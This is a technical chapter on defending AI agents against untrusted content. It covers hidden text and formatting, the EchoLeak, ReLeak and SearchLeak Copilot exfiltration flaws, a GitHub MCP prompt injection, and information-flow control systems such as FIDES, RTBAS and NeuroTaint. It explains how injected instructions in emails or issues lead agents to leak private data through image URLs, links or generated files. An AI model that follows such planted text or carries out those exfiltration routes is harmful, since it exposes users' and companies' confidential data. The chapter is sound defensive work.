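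Some defences let outsiders affect what an agent can do even when their text contains no request. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a monitor that withdraws certain tools once an agent reads untrusted content. In the strictest version, the agent doesn't get them back until a new session begins, so anyone who can email Alex can make the agent lose those tools for the rest of the session. Alex may accept this, since the interruption is predictable and the sender can't choose which tools are withdrawn.

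A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. An untrusted sender's request could restrict only what the agent does with that sender's own text, and could never stop the agent from telling Alex about the text or the request. Alex would then decide what happens next. The supplier could ask the agent not to forward its paragraph, but couldn't hold up other invoices or keep Priya's figure out of the quarterly report.

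The rule would still cause some obstruction. A harassing email might end with "do not show this to personnel", and the agent would have to ask Alex before passing it on, even though it should be passed on. The rule also requires the agent to know who wrote each part of an email. If "do not forward" appears near the end of the supplier's paragraph and nothing marks where Priya's own text resumes, the agent can't tell whose text the request covers. It should then hold back the whole email and show Alex the sentence, because Priya may have written it.

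## Formatting, links and hidden characters

If Priya indented the supplier's paragraph when she pasted it, the indent may be the only sign of which words are the supplier's. A program that copies her email as plain text removes the indent along with the fonts and colours. It also removes the strikethrough from the old sales figure, so an agent that takes the first number it finds will enter the $4.6 million that Priya withdrew.

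Formatting can carry meaning. It can also make software do something, such as request an image, or cause a person and a model to read different text in the same email. An agent that treats all formatting alike will mishandle at least one of these cases.

### Marks that change the meaning

Losing a strike-through can reverse the meaning of a text, much like losing the word "not". Losing tracked changes can also corrupt a contract. If an editor deleted "30" and inserted "60", a careless copy may read "payment within 3060 days" or contain only the old number.

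The meaning of a table cell depends on its position. Suppose the row for the northern region has an empty cell for July and 1.4 for August. A program that joins the cells with spaces produces "North 1.4", and the August figure now looks like July's. Quotation marks and indents show who is speaking. Without them, a reader of "The supplier wrote: We can't deliver before March. We should cancel the order" can't tell who wants to cancel.

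An agent can keep a record that text was deleted without keeping the deleted words. If a company changes its price in a contract with tracked changes, the file still contains the earlier price even when the screen doesn't show it, and the other side in the negotiation perhaps shouldn't see it. An agent sending the contract outside the company should remove the earlier price, but a colleague reviewing the draft may need both versions.

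### Formatting that acts

When a mail program requests the small image in Priya's email, whoever runs the server that holds it learns that someone opened the message and when. Newsletter senders count their readers this way. The request can also carry data out, because a web address can include almost any text after the host name. A link can carry data out in the same way when somebody clicks it, and many chat services fetch a linked page as soon as a message appears, to show a preview.

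Spreadsheets treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. If an agent exports a supplier's product codes and one of them is "=2+3", the spreadsheet shows 5. That is only a nuisance, but some spreadsheet functions request web pages, so a formula can also send data to an outside server.

Terminals, the text windows in which programmers run commands, respond to control codes that change colours, move the cursor or erase a line. When a developer displays a log file in a terminal, such a code in the file could erase a warning from the screen, though a coding agent reading the same file would still see it.

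### Text that only one reader gets

White words on a white background are invisible to Alex, but a model receives them as ordinary text in the email. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also includes characters with no visible form. A zero-width space in the middle of "confidential" stops a simple keyword filter from finding the word, and a long run of invisible characters can encode a whole message. A model may follow a hidden instruction for the same reasons it follows a visible one, but Alex can't see the hidden one.

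Alex can also see words that the model doesn't get. A model given only the extracted text misses "DRAFT" stamped across a scanned page, or "not before Friday" inside a picture.

Hidden text often has a legitimate purpose. Web pages include descriptions for blind people's screen readers, and marketing emails contain a hidden line that the inbox shows as a preview. An invisible character placed after a heart symbol signals that it should appear as the red emoji instead of the plain black one. Persian spelling uses another invisible character to keep certain neighbouring letters from joining, so a filter that deleted every invisible character would misspell a lot of Persian.

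### Why plain text isn't safe

Keeping everything preserves the strike-through, but also the image request and the white words. Pasting as plain text loses the strike-through and the indent but keeps the zero-width characters, since those are text. It also turns the white words into normal ones, so later readers can't tell that the author hid them.

Storing content as plain text doesn't reliably prevent effects either. Many chat programs read Markdown, which uses a few punctuation marks around an address to make a link or an image, so text that did nothing in a file can become a working link or image again when an agent posts it. Similarly, the product code "=2+3" is harmless in a database but becomes a formula when someone exports the table to a spreadsheet.

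### A conversion in five steps

A safer conversion of Priya's email would go like this:

1. **Parse the email.** A program reads the markup and builds a structure of paragraphs, tables, links and images. Searching the raw text for suspicious patterns is weaker, because most formats allow several ways of writing the same thing.
2. **Keep a short list of meaningful marks.** Deletions, insertions, quotations, headings, lists and table cells belong on it. Fonts and colours mostly don't, though a team that marks overdue items in red would have to add that.
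3. **Make effects inert.** The program replaces images with a note, writes links out as text that no one can click, and stores formulas as characters. It removes control codes.
4. **Expose or remove what a person can't see.** Text that the author hid goes to Alex with a warning, or gets deleted. Invisible characters stay only where the writing system needs them.
5. **Record the changes.** A list of what the program altered goes into a separate record, with a hash of the original email, because the cleaned text will no longer match any signature on it.

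The result might read:

> Sales came to [deleted: $4.6 million] $4.2 million. Please don't share this before Friday. [remote image removed] [quoted from supplier: one paragraph, withheld]

The supplier could try to mislead the next reader by typing "[end of quotation]" in the email. The program therefore has to alter any such brackets in the incoming text or store its own marks in separate fields that the email's sender can't write to.

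Step 4 is the hardest to get right. A program can compare the text colour with the background colour, but senders can also hide text by shrinking it, covering it or moving it off the page. A more thorough method is to display the email in a sandbox with no network access, run text recognition on a screenshot, and compare the result with the text in the markup. Words that appear in only one need a closer look. This method takes longer and makes mistakes with small print, so it suits mail from outside the company better than every message.

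The steps give different results for each place the agent writes to:

| Part of the email | Team chat | Database | Second agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck-out figure | Leave it out | Leave it out, or put it in a column for past values | Keep it, marked as deleted |
| Remote image | Remove it | Remove it | Replace it with a note |
| Ordinary link | Show the address as text, with previews off | Store it as text | Replace it with a reference number |
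| Text that starts with an equals sign | No change | Store it unchanged; neutralise it on export to a spreadsheet | No change |
| Hidden text | Remove it and tell Alex | Remove it | Withhold it and note that it existed |

Cleaning text once on arrival isn't enough, as the database row for formulas shows. An apostrophe before the product code "=2+3" would stop a spreadsheet from running it as a formula, but would corrupt the code for every other program. Software should add the protection when it writes text into a format that could act on it.

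A prompt has its own control codes, which mark where each message begins and ends. If the email contains one of these codes, the program should encode it as ordinary characters so that the supplier can't appear to start a new message from the user.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending one email, without the victim clicking anything (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). When Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, the outsider's text could direct it to data from inside the company. The data then left the company in the address of an image, which the browser requested when it displayed Copilot's answer.

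Two properties didn't travel with the content. The email came from outside the organisation, but this didn't limit what data its text could be used to access. Ravia calls this a "scope violation". The restrictions on who could read the internal data also didn't apply to the image request. Anything in Copilot's context window could have leaked, including the chat history, the files and mail it had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation.

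Copilot had a filter that removed external links from its answers, but according to Ravia, it missed some valid ways of writing links. This is a good reason for parsing in step 1.

In its June 11 advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. It states that it had already fully mitigated the flaw, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it, but it doesn't describe the fix. In its public vulnerability record, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. This means the fault lay in the handling of output as well as input. Removing every image from the outsider's email wouldn't have helped, because Copilot wrote the harmful address itself. A program therefore has to apply step 3 to whatever the model produces.

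EchoLeak also weakens an assumption in FIDES, the Microsoft research system. FIDES's trust rule treats an answer to the user as inconsequential, but displaying an answer can make the browser contact a stranger's server before the user reads it. The assumption is safe only if displaying the answer can't trigger a request.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that leaks private data by putting it in a link's address. The attack had already been seen in a dozen products.

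### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), which announced three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Each again began with an email that the victim never had to open. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) and Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email", 2026) are press reports that summarise Cato's findings.

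| What carried the data | What sent it out | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The address of an image in Copilot's answer | The browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the data on | November 15 |
| A link in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created | Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background | November 11 |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code reached an outside server from an environment meant to have no network | September 17 |

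As in EchoLeak, text from outside the company gained influence over confidential data inside it. The flaws exposed roughly whatever the user had permission to access, because Copilot could reach the same data. Cato knew of no real attacks or affected customers.

Cato had reported all three by August 20, so the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. How the fixes work isn't public, and when Faisal wrote, two of the three vulnerability records still had only reserved numbers and no details. Cato concluded that too little had improved since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft did patch all three flaws, and the third has a public severity score of 8.6.

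Approving hosts does not fully close the image route, because an approved service that forwards requests to other addresses is itself a public channel. A company that follows Microsoft's advice and treats unapproved hosts as public channels would probably still approve Bing. Data could already leave through Bing in SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis found and that Microsoft had patched by June 2026, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). That attack needed one click. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) lists a timing fault while HTML is being displayed among the flaw's causes, which suggests that cleaning has to finish before anything is displayed.

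Antipov reports that in Cato's tests with the generated files, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. The phrase "when displayed or opened" therefore has to include when a background program indexes or previews a file. An agent's software should clean a file before saving it, rather than when somebody asks to see it.

The third route broke the isolation of the environment where code runs, so cleaning text wouldn't have stopped it. Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that such environments had no network traffic in or out. The remedy is isolation that works, and perhaps a second barrier outside it.

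Removing every link from an agent's output would close the first two routes but make reports hard to check. A compromise is to let the model choose links but not write them. The program numbers each address in the source documents, the model cites a number, and the program inserts the stored address unchanged. The model then can't add a sales figure to the address, but its choice of address can still reveal a little. If an attacker supplied *n* of the addresses, a request for one of them can convey up to log₂ *n* bits, or 4 bits for 16 addresses. The output should exclude images unless the program already holds a copy, because browsers load them automatically.

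### Signed records made of invisible characters

Step 4 conflicts with a standard meant to protect provenance. C2PA (2026), a coalition that publishes specifications for signed records of where content came from, has a method for attaching such a record to plain text as invisible characters. A program that removes these characters also removes the record.

The method uses variation selectors, the characters that choose between the red heart and the black one. Unicode has 256 of them, and a byte has 256 possible values, so one selector can stand for each byte of the record. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes and 240 take four. A record of *n* bytes with evenly spread values therefore grows to about

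*n* × (16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 ≈ 3.94*n*

bytes. A 10,000-byte record adds 10,000 invisible characters and some 39 kilobytes to what may be a two-line message.

Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the C2PA scheme with Unicode's technical committee in January, in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They argue that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard's requirements for variation selectors. The committee had earlier reviewed a proposal for invisible characters that would declare AI involvement, and generally agreed that such information belongs in markup and that control characters can break searching and the shaping of letters. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several similar devices, including invisible language tags. Constable and Hadley concede that the C2PA scheme is unlikely to harm search or shaping, and they recommend no particular action.

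They suspect that the scheme seemed urgent because the EU requires AI-generated text to be marked. The EU's code of practice now calls for only a watermark in loose text such as chat messages, which weakens that motive.

Version 2.4 of the specification still includes the invisible method, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells services based on it. The method's main advantage, as Encypher points out, is that the record survives copying and pasting. The current version also allows a labelled block in a comment or at the head of a file, and an element in the header of a web page.

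These alternatives aren't entirely visible either. *c2pa-structured-text* lists Markdown and HTML comments among the places for the block, and comments don't appear on the finished page, although a model reading the source would get them. Both alternatives can also hold a web address in place of the record. If a program fetches that address to check the provenance, it contacts a server chosen by whoever wrote the text, so it should treat the address like any other link.

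An agent can avoid most of the conflict by handling the invisible record before it cleans the text. The record starts with a fixed identifier, so a program can recognise it, separate it from the text and check the signature against the original. The program can then store the record and the result of the check with the rest of the content's provenance, and pass on clean text. C2PA's guidance supports this kind of storage, since it allows repositories that keep records apart from the content they describe. The program should apply a stricter test to any invisible characters that remain. It can keep a single variation selector after a character that has variants, but it should remove a run of several hundred, which has no use in ordinary writing and could hold an instruction to a model or a copy of someone's mail.

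The record would be of little use in a context window anyway, because a model can't reliably check a signature by reading it. The rare characters may also take up several tokens each. Encypher's software reports an error when it finds more than one invisible record in a text, so if Alex's agent joined two signed passages and kept both records, the result would fail the check even though neither passage had changed.

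The drawback of extraction is that if Alex later copies a clean paragraph from the team chat into an email to a journalist, no record goes with it, whereas a record in hidden characters might have survived the copying. If an exact, signed quotation has to leave the company, the agent should probably send the original file. A missing record proves nothing in any case, because anyone can strip the characters out.

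## What a model's output inherits from its inputs

Software can track a copied sentence fairly easily by matching its words, but agents mostly write new sentences. Suppose Alex's agent has read Priya's email when Marco asks in the team chat whether the summer party could have a bigger budget. The agent replies that it should be fine after such a strong quarter. The reply copies no wording from the email, but Marco has learned roughly what Priya wanted to keep back until Friday. An injected instruction can be just as hard to trace. If the agent obeys the supplier's paragraph and forwards the email, the tool call contains an outside address and a message number, but nothing to show that a stranger proposed the action.

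In an ordinary program, the code shows what depends on what. A line that sets *c* to *a* + *b* makes *c* depend on both, so a tracking tool can label *c* accordingly. A language model computes each token from the whole context window, and the output doesn't show which parts affected it. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that every piece of data in an agent's history could in theory influence its next tool call.

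### The cautious rule

The safe assumption is that all of it did. If the messages in the context window have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the model's output gets their join:

label(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

After Alex's agent has read Priya's email, Marco's email and a web page, everything it writes, even a reply that just says "Thanks", is untrusted, and only Alex may read it.

Because the rule assumes every possible influence, it can't miss one from correctly labelled text, but it will often assume influences that didn't exist. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats anything more precise as an open research problem and warns of "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

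### One pass through the FIDES loop

Costa and colleagues built their system, FIDES, on this rule. Their design has a planner, which keeps the conversation history and chooses the next step, and a loop that queries the model and runs the tools. In its basic form, without the placeholders that FIDES adds, one pass goes like this:

1. A message arrives with a label. It may be Alex's request, a tool's result or the model's own reply. Requests from the user normally start out trusted and public.
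2. The planner adds the message to the history and updates the history's label: new label = old label ⊔ message label.
3. If the message is a request or a tool result, the loop sends the history to the model, and the model's reply inherits the history's label.
4. If the reply proposes a tool call, the name of the tool and each argument get the reply's label.
5. A program compares those labels with the policy for that tool, such as the trusted-action rule or the recipient check. If the call fails, the program doesn't run it.
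6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on any stored data the tool may have read. Whatever the tool may have written gets the same label.
7. The result goes back to step 1 as a new message. The loop ends when the model answers the user, and that answer has a label too.

Step 6 stops an agent from removing a secret's confidentiality label by saving the secret to a file and reading it back. Only step 5 blocks calls. When a call is blocked, Costa and colleagues tell the model that it broke a policy and let the model continue, so it can look for another way to finish the task.

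### The GitHub issue

Microsoft's example of a stranger who asks for private code in a public repository comes from a real demonstration. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on May 26, 2025, described the attack on agents connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The attacker posted the request as an issue, a public note usually meant for reporting bugs. In it, the attacker praised the project, regretted that its author wasn't better known, and asked for the README files of all the author's repositories.

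heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that this took no bug in GitHub's software. The agent could open the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, identifies the combination as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

In Microsoft's version, the history's label changes as follows.

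| Agent's step | Label on the new text | Label on the history |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the request to deal with open issues | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Reads the attacker's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Obeys it and opens a private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to post a comment on the public issue | Untrusted, private | The program blocks the call |

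The injection works until the last row. The model follows the issue's instructions and fetches the private files, and the program allows this because reading them changes nothing and shows them to nobody new. Two parts of the trifecta correspond to the two halves of the label, and the public comment is the third part. The join would be the same if the agent had read the private repository before the issue.

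But an honest agent can end up with the same label. For example, a customer reports a crash in a public issue, and the agent finds the cause in private code. When the agent tries to reply "Fixed in the next release," the program blocks that reply too, even though it is harmless.

### How one email taints a day's work

Over-tainting of this kind builds up quickly because the history's label never becomes less restrictive. If Alex's agent opens the supplier's text at its third step, every later call in that conversation counts as untrusted. At step 20, the agent can't book a meeting room for Alex without asking, even though Alex requested the room and the supplier never mentioned one.

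*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless email with a ten-item to-do list. Once the agent has read the list, the user has to approve each item that requires a consequential action separately, which means answering ten questions.

Splitting the work among several agents helps somewhat, because each has its own history. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much it helps, without using a language model. Each task is a random network of tool calls, usually 20, some of which need the results of others. Certain calls introduce a sensitive label, which then attaches to any agent that receives the data, even if it only passes the data on. They measured harm as the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it.

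Layouts that relied on go-betweens had the most affected calls. With four sensitive calls in a task and five working agents, a star layout, with an orchestrator in the middle, had about 5 percentage points more affected calls than a layout in which agents that depended on each other communicated directly. A hierarchy had about 4 points more and a ring about 3. Across nine layouts, the label spread less when there were more direct links (rank correlation −0.96). This is awkward for designers because an orchestrator that hands out work to other agents is a natural way to build such a system, but it picks up the label of everything it relays.

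Adding agents also reduced tainting, as did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, such as one that does all the banking. But more agents can mean more connections to watch. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. No layout eliminated tainting, and even with only the links a task needed, sensitive labels still reached calls that hadn't introduced them. However, the simulation counts labelled calls, which a real policy wouldn't necessarily block.

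### Passing text along without reading it

The meeting room booking at step 20 became untrusted only because the model had read the supplier's text. The model may never have needed that text, so withholding it may be a better remedy.

FIDES uses placeholders, which Costa and colleagues call variables, for text that would make the history's label more restrictive. The model receives only a name, such as #read_emails_0.subject, so the history's label doesn't change. The hidden text keeps its own label, and the program fills it in just before the check on a tool call.

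FIDES has a quarantined model for tasks that need more than passing text along. The planning model sends it a question and the names of some variables. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of the labels on everything the quarantined model received. The planning model sees only the new variable's name. The idea comes from Willison's 2023 proposal for a "dual LLM" design.

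The planning model can also open a variable and read it. The history then takes on the variable's label, and over-tainting starts.

Suppose Alex asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The emails are untrusted, and the agent may send a message only if the choice to send it is trusted.

| Design | How the agent does it | Label on the choice to send | Outcome |
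|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | Reads the emails, writes the summary, sends it | Untrusted | The program blocks the message |
| Variables only | Has to open the emails to summarise them, then sends the summary | Untrusted | The program blocks the message |
| Variables and a quarantined model | Has the quarantined model write the summary, then sends the variable unopened | Trusted | The message goes out |

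If Alex had wanted the emails forwarded unchanged, variables alone would have been enough, because the planning model can forward an email without reading it. Checking the emails for a meeting invitation and adding any invitation to the calendar would be harder. The next action would depend on what the emails contain, so the planning model would need some information about them. FIDES can limit that information to a yes or no from the quarantined model, which exposes the planning model to little untrusted content.

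The summary may still be wrong. One of the emails could contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and if the quarantined model followed it, the colleague would receive a blank message. Costa and colleagues accept this, and suggest a stricter policy that also requires trusted content where it matters, but under that policy the agent couldn't send the summary. The same problem affects Alex's database. A quarantined model can extract the figure $4.2 million from Priya's email, but if the label on the email's text also covers the supplier's paragraph, the figure is as untrusted as that paragraph.

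Using variables doesn't allow more people to read the content either. Alex is still the only permitted reader of a summary of Priya's email and Marco's, whichever model wrote it.

### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 goals for an attacker, who plants instructions in the data the agent reads. They labelled a type of field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so a single attack in an email's body meant that every email body was labelled untrusted.

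With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against any planner. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected these after inspecting them. They had found cases of this sort in which the program had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only changed some wording. With checks off, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Variables alone therefore don't guarantee protection, because the model can still open one and act on its contents.

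Since the basic planner was equally safe with checks on, the case for FIDES rests on how much work it gets done. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
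| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The Slack column illustrates the damage from over-tainting. The same planner with the same model dropped from 93.3% to 20% because the program blocked calls that were all harmless in this test.

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the basic planner with checks completed 42%, the 8% gain that Costa and colleagues report. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the gain was 16%. FIDES did worse than the basic planner in the travel setting because the policy there allows many tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding that text brought little benefit, and GPT-4o kept mixing up the variables. With o1, FIDES's completion rate in that setting rose from 41% to 68%.

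The added machinery reduces task completion even with all checks off. With o1, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner. With GPT-4o the gap was 23.7 percentage points, so keeping the loss small depends on using a model that handles variables well. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The differences between tasks should last longer, because many of the banking tasks consist of reading a file and following the instructions in it, which better handling of variables can't make safe under the trusted-action rule.

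In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the descriptions were stored in variables because strangers could have written them. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading any of the descriptions. This broke no rule and counted as a success on the benchmark, although a person would probably have wanted to know what the payment was for.

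Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of protected and unprotected agents should count how often each asks the user for approval, rather than assume that both work alone, because real products ask before most consequential actions. They reran AgentDojo with o3-mini and had the basic agent request approval for every consequential call. It finished 24.3% of tasks without asking the user. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a call failed the policy, raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. On this measure, labels reduce interruptions while keeping the same level of safety.

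Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on FIDES and uses the same checks, but the model knows the labels and policies in advance and has to justify opening a variable first. In FIDES, the model might open an email for no good reason and be unable to send anything two steps later. Once Prudentia has opened one variable without the user's approval, it also opens all the others, since the history is already tainted and hiding the rest gains nothing.

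When a task doesn't depend on untrusted text, an agent can complete it without asking the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues showed this on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent has to comment on or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia resisted every attack without asking the user for approval. But upvoting a post doesn't require reading it, so these tasks suit the method unusually well.

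### Looking for the inputs that mattered

Some researchers hide text before the model reads it, while others let the model's history fill up and then try to work out which parts affected a particular output. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between tracking with variables, as in FIDES, running the model several times, and asking a model to judge the flow of information.

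*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui and co-authors, uses repeated runs. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of the inputs that gives much the same answer as the full set, then generates the answer again from that subset alone. If the answer about the meeting room comes out the same without the supplier's email, the software drops the email and its label. Generating the answer again matters for safety because the model that writes the final answer never receives the email, so the software doesn't have to rely on an estimate that the email probably had no effect.

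Trying every subset is impractical for a long history, since *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. A faster version searches by label instead. Zhong and colleagues, who offer a competing method, calculate that this version still takes 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label. They add that it labels only the model's response and has no procedure for tool calls.

RTBAS needs one screening step for each output. The program divides the history into marked regions, and a screener picks out those that matter for the next step. The program joins the labels on those regions and blanks out every region whose label exceeds the joined label. The model then works from what is left. If its proposed tool call breaks that tool's policy, the program asks the user.

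Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that receives the history and reasons about which regions are relevant. The other uses attention scores, numbers from inside a model that indicate how strongly each input token affects an output token. Commercial models don't expose these scores, so the screener takes them from a small open model that processes the same text. A trained classifier then uses the scores to decide whether each region is relevant.

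A screener's mistakes mostly cause inconvenience. If it keeps too much, the user gets needless questions, and if it keeps too little, the model lacks something it needed. Zhong and colleagues are nearly right to say that such mistakes can't compromise security, since the blanked regions never reach the model that acts. But the screener itself reads everything, so hidden text could still affect which other regions it blanks.

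On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped all the attacks that violated its policy. One other attack got through because it was in text supposedly written by the user, which the labels treated as trusted. Task completion without attacks fell by 10% with the language model as screener and by 7.4% with attention scores. The Slack tasks were again the hardest, at 22% and 33%, since many of them involve reading an untrusted web page and acting on it. With the language-model screener, the average banking task cost 3.2 cents instead of 1.5 and took 9.7 seconds instead of 4.4.

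Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller test of how precise the labels were. They wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as passport numbers and past orders, and noted which categories of data each tool call actually used. The language-model screener identified the exact set 70% of the time. Attention scores did so 57% of the time, the same as the cautious rule, which assumes that every call used everything.

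*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three directions for finer tracking. A label could record how much information an output holds about each source, not just whether it holds any. Software could remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change, which is close to what Siddiqui and co-authors do. Or researchers could study the model's internal workings well enough to trace how information flows through them. All three would replace certainty with an estimate, and a program that blocks bank transfers needs a known limit on how wrong that estimate can be.

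### Tracing flows after the event

An auditor can tolerate estimates more easily, because a wrong one wastes an investigator's time but doesn't release anyone's data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run for three kinds of flow from untrusted sources to sensitive actions.

| Kind of flow | Example | How NeuroTaint looks for it |
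|---|---|---|
| Explicit content propagation | A web page tells the agent to put a confidential patient note in a memo, reworded; the memo describes the patient's cancer treatment | Searches for a planted marker, shared wording or similar meaning |
| Implicit control influence | A search result makes the agent send its research to an outside address when it would normally have run some code | Asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the result |
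| Asynchronous provenance reuse | The agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and puts it in a report three days later | Saves the source label with the stored text and restores it on retrieval |

Marco's question about the party budget could involve either of the first two. If the agent writes that the quarter was strong, it has passed on the content in new words. If it approves the bigger budget because of the figure, the influence appears only in the decision, and comparing texts would not find it.

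Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content was supposed to reach or influence a sensitive action. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real flows found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, with 16 false alarms and 13 misses. FIDES scored 0.522, with 106 false alarms and 92 misses. A coin toss scores about 0.5 on a test that is half positive and half negative.

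FIDES may work better than its score here indicates. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, around the three flows that NeuroTaint looks for. On the older public benchmarks they tried, which test whether an agent did something unsafe, the two systems scored the same or nearly the same. The FIDES baseline also flagged nothing in 4 of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a connection problem than a failure to detect. Excluding those four would raise its score to about 0.58. NeuroTaint also required a much closer match in meaning (0.95 instead of 0.60) under what Cai and colleagues call safe-control policies. If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, the stricter threshold itself would have kept false alarms down.

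The larger problem is that the two systems do different jobs. FIDES decides whether to allow an action before it happens. It deliberately treats possible influence as real, so its design leads to false alarms when it is used for an audit. It should also handle implicit influence better than the baseline did. In the search-result example, the model either never sees the result or reads it, which makes its choice of tool untrusted. If the model reads it, the trusted-action rule would block the call without proof that the result caused it.

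NeuroTaint can't stop an action such as sending an email, because it reads the log afterward. It takes about a quarter of a second per run and can identify the source that probably caused an action, which a blanket "untrusted" label can't. This would help an investigator find out which of forty documents misled an agent.

The benchmark's labels also describe what each scenario was meant to do, even if the agent did something else. When Cai and colleagues switched the agent's model from GPT-4.1 mini to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall dropped from 0.935 to 0.547. They attribute the drop largely to Opus refusing the attacks, so some of the flows NeuroTaint "missed" probably never happened.

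### What the choice of action gives away

Implicit flows cause more trouble for confidentiality than for trust because the trusted-action rule examines the label on the agent's choice of tool, while the recipient check examines only the data in the message. Costa and colleagues prove that their loop satisfies explicit secrecy, but that guarantee doesn't cover implicit flows either.

To define it, take two possible states of all the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that are identical in every public place and may differ in their secrets. Write this as *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂. Now fix the sequence of actions the agent took, and let *g* be the effect of that sequence on the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such pair,

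*g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

Changing the secrets would not have changed anything public if the agent had still taken the same actions, but the secrets may be why it took those actions.

For example, suppose an agent refreshes a public web page only when sales have passed $4 million. Explicit secrecy holds because, with the agent's actions fixed, the refresh is the same whatever the sales figure was. But anyone who knows this rule and sees the page refresh can still tell that sales have passed $4 million.

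Each such choice reveals one bit, so an attacker who can arrange seven of them can learn Priya's $4.2 million sales figure exactly. Seven yes-or-no choices can distinguish 128 cases, and there are only 100 possible figures between zero and $9.9 million in steps of $100,000. The trusted-action rule makes this hard to arrange through an injected instruction if the program applies the rule even to actions as minor as a refresh. An honest agent can leak in the same way by accident, for example if it answers all of Marco's questions promptly except the one about sales.

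Non-interference is a stronger property that requires the public result to be the same even if the secrets would have changed the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive for agents.

Variables could close part of the gap, because a planning model that never reads the sales figure can't make choices that depend on it. FIDES can hide confidential text this way, but in the AgentDojo tests it hid only untrusted text, and the planning model read secrets freely. Hiding a secret also works only when the agent can do the job without it. An agent can't decide whether to order extra stock, for instance, without knowing how the quarter went.

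## When a label may be removed or relaxed

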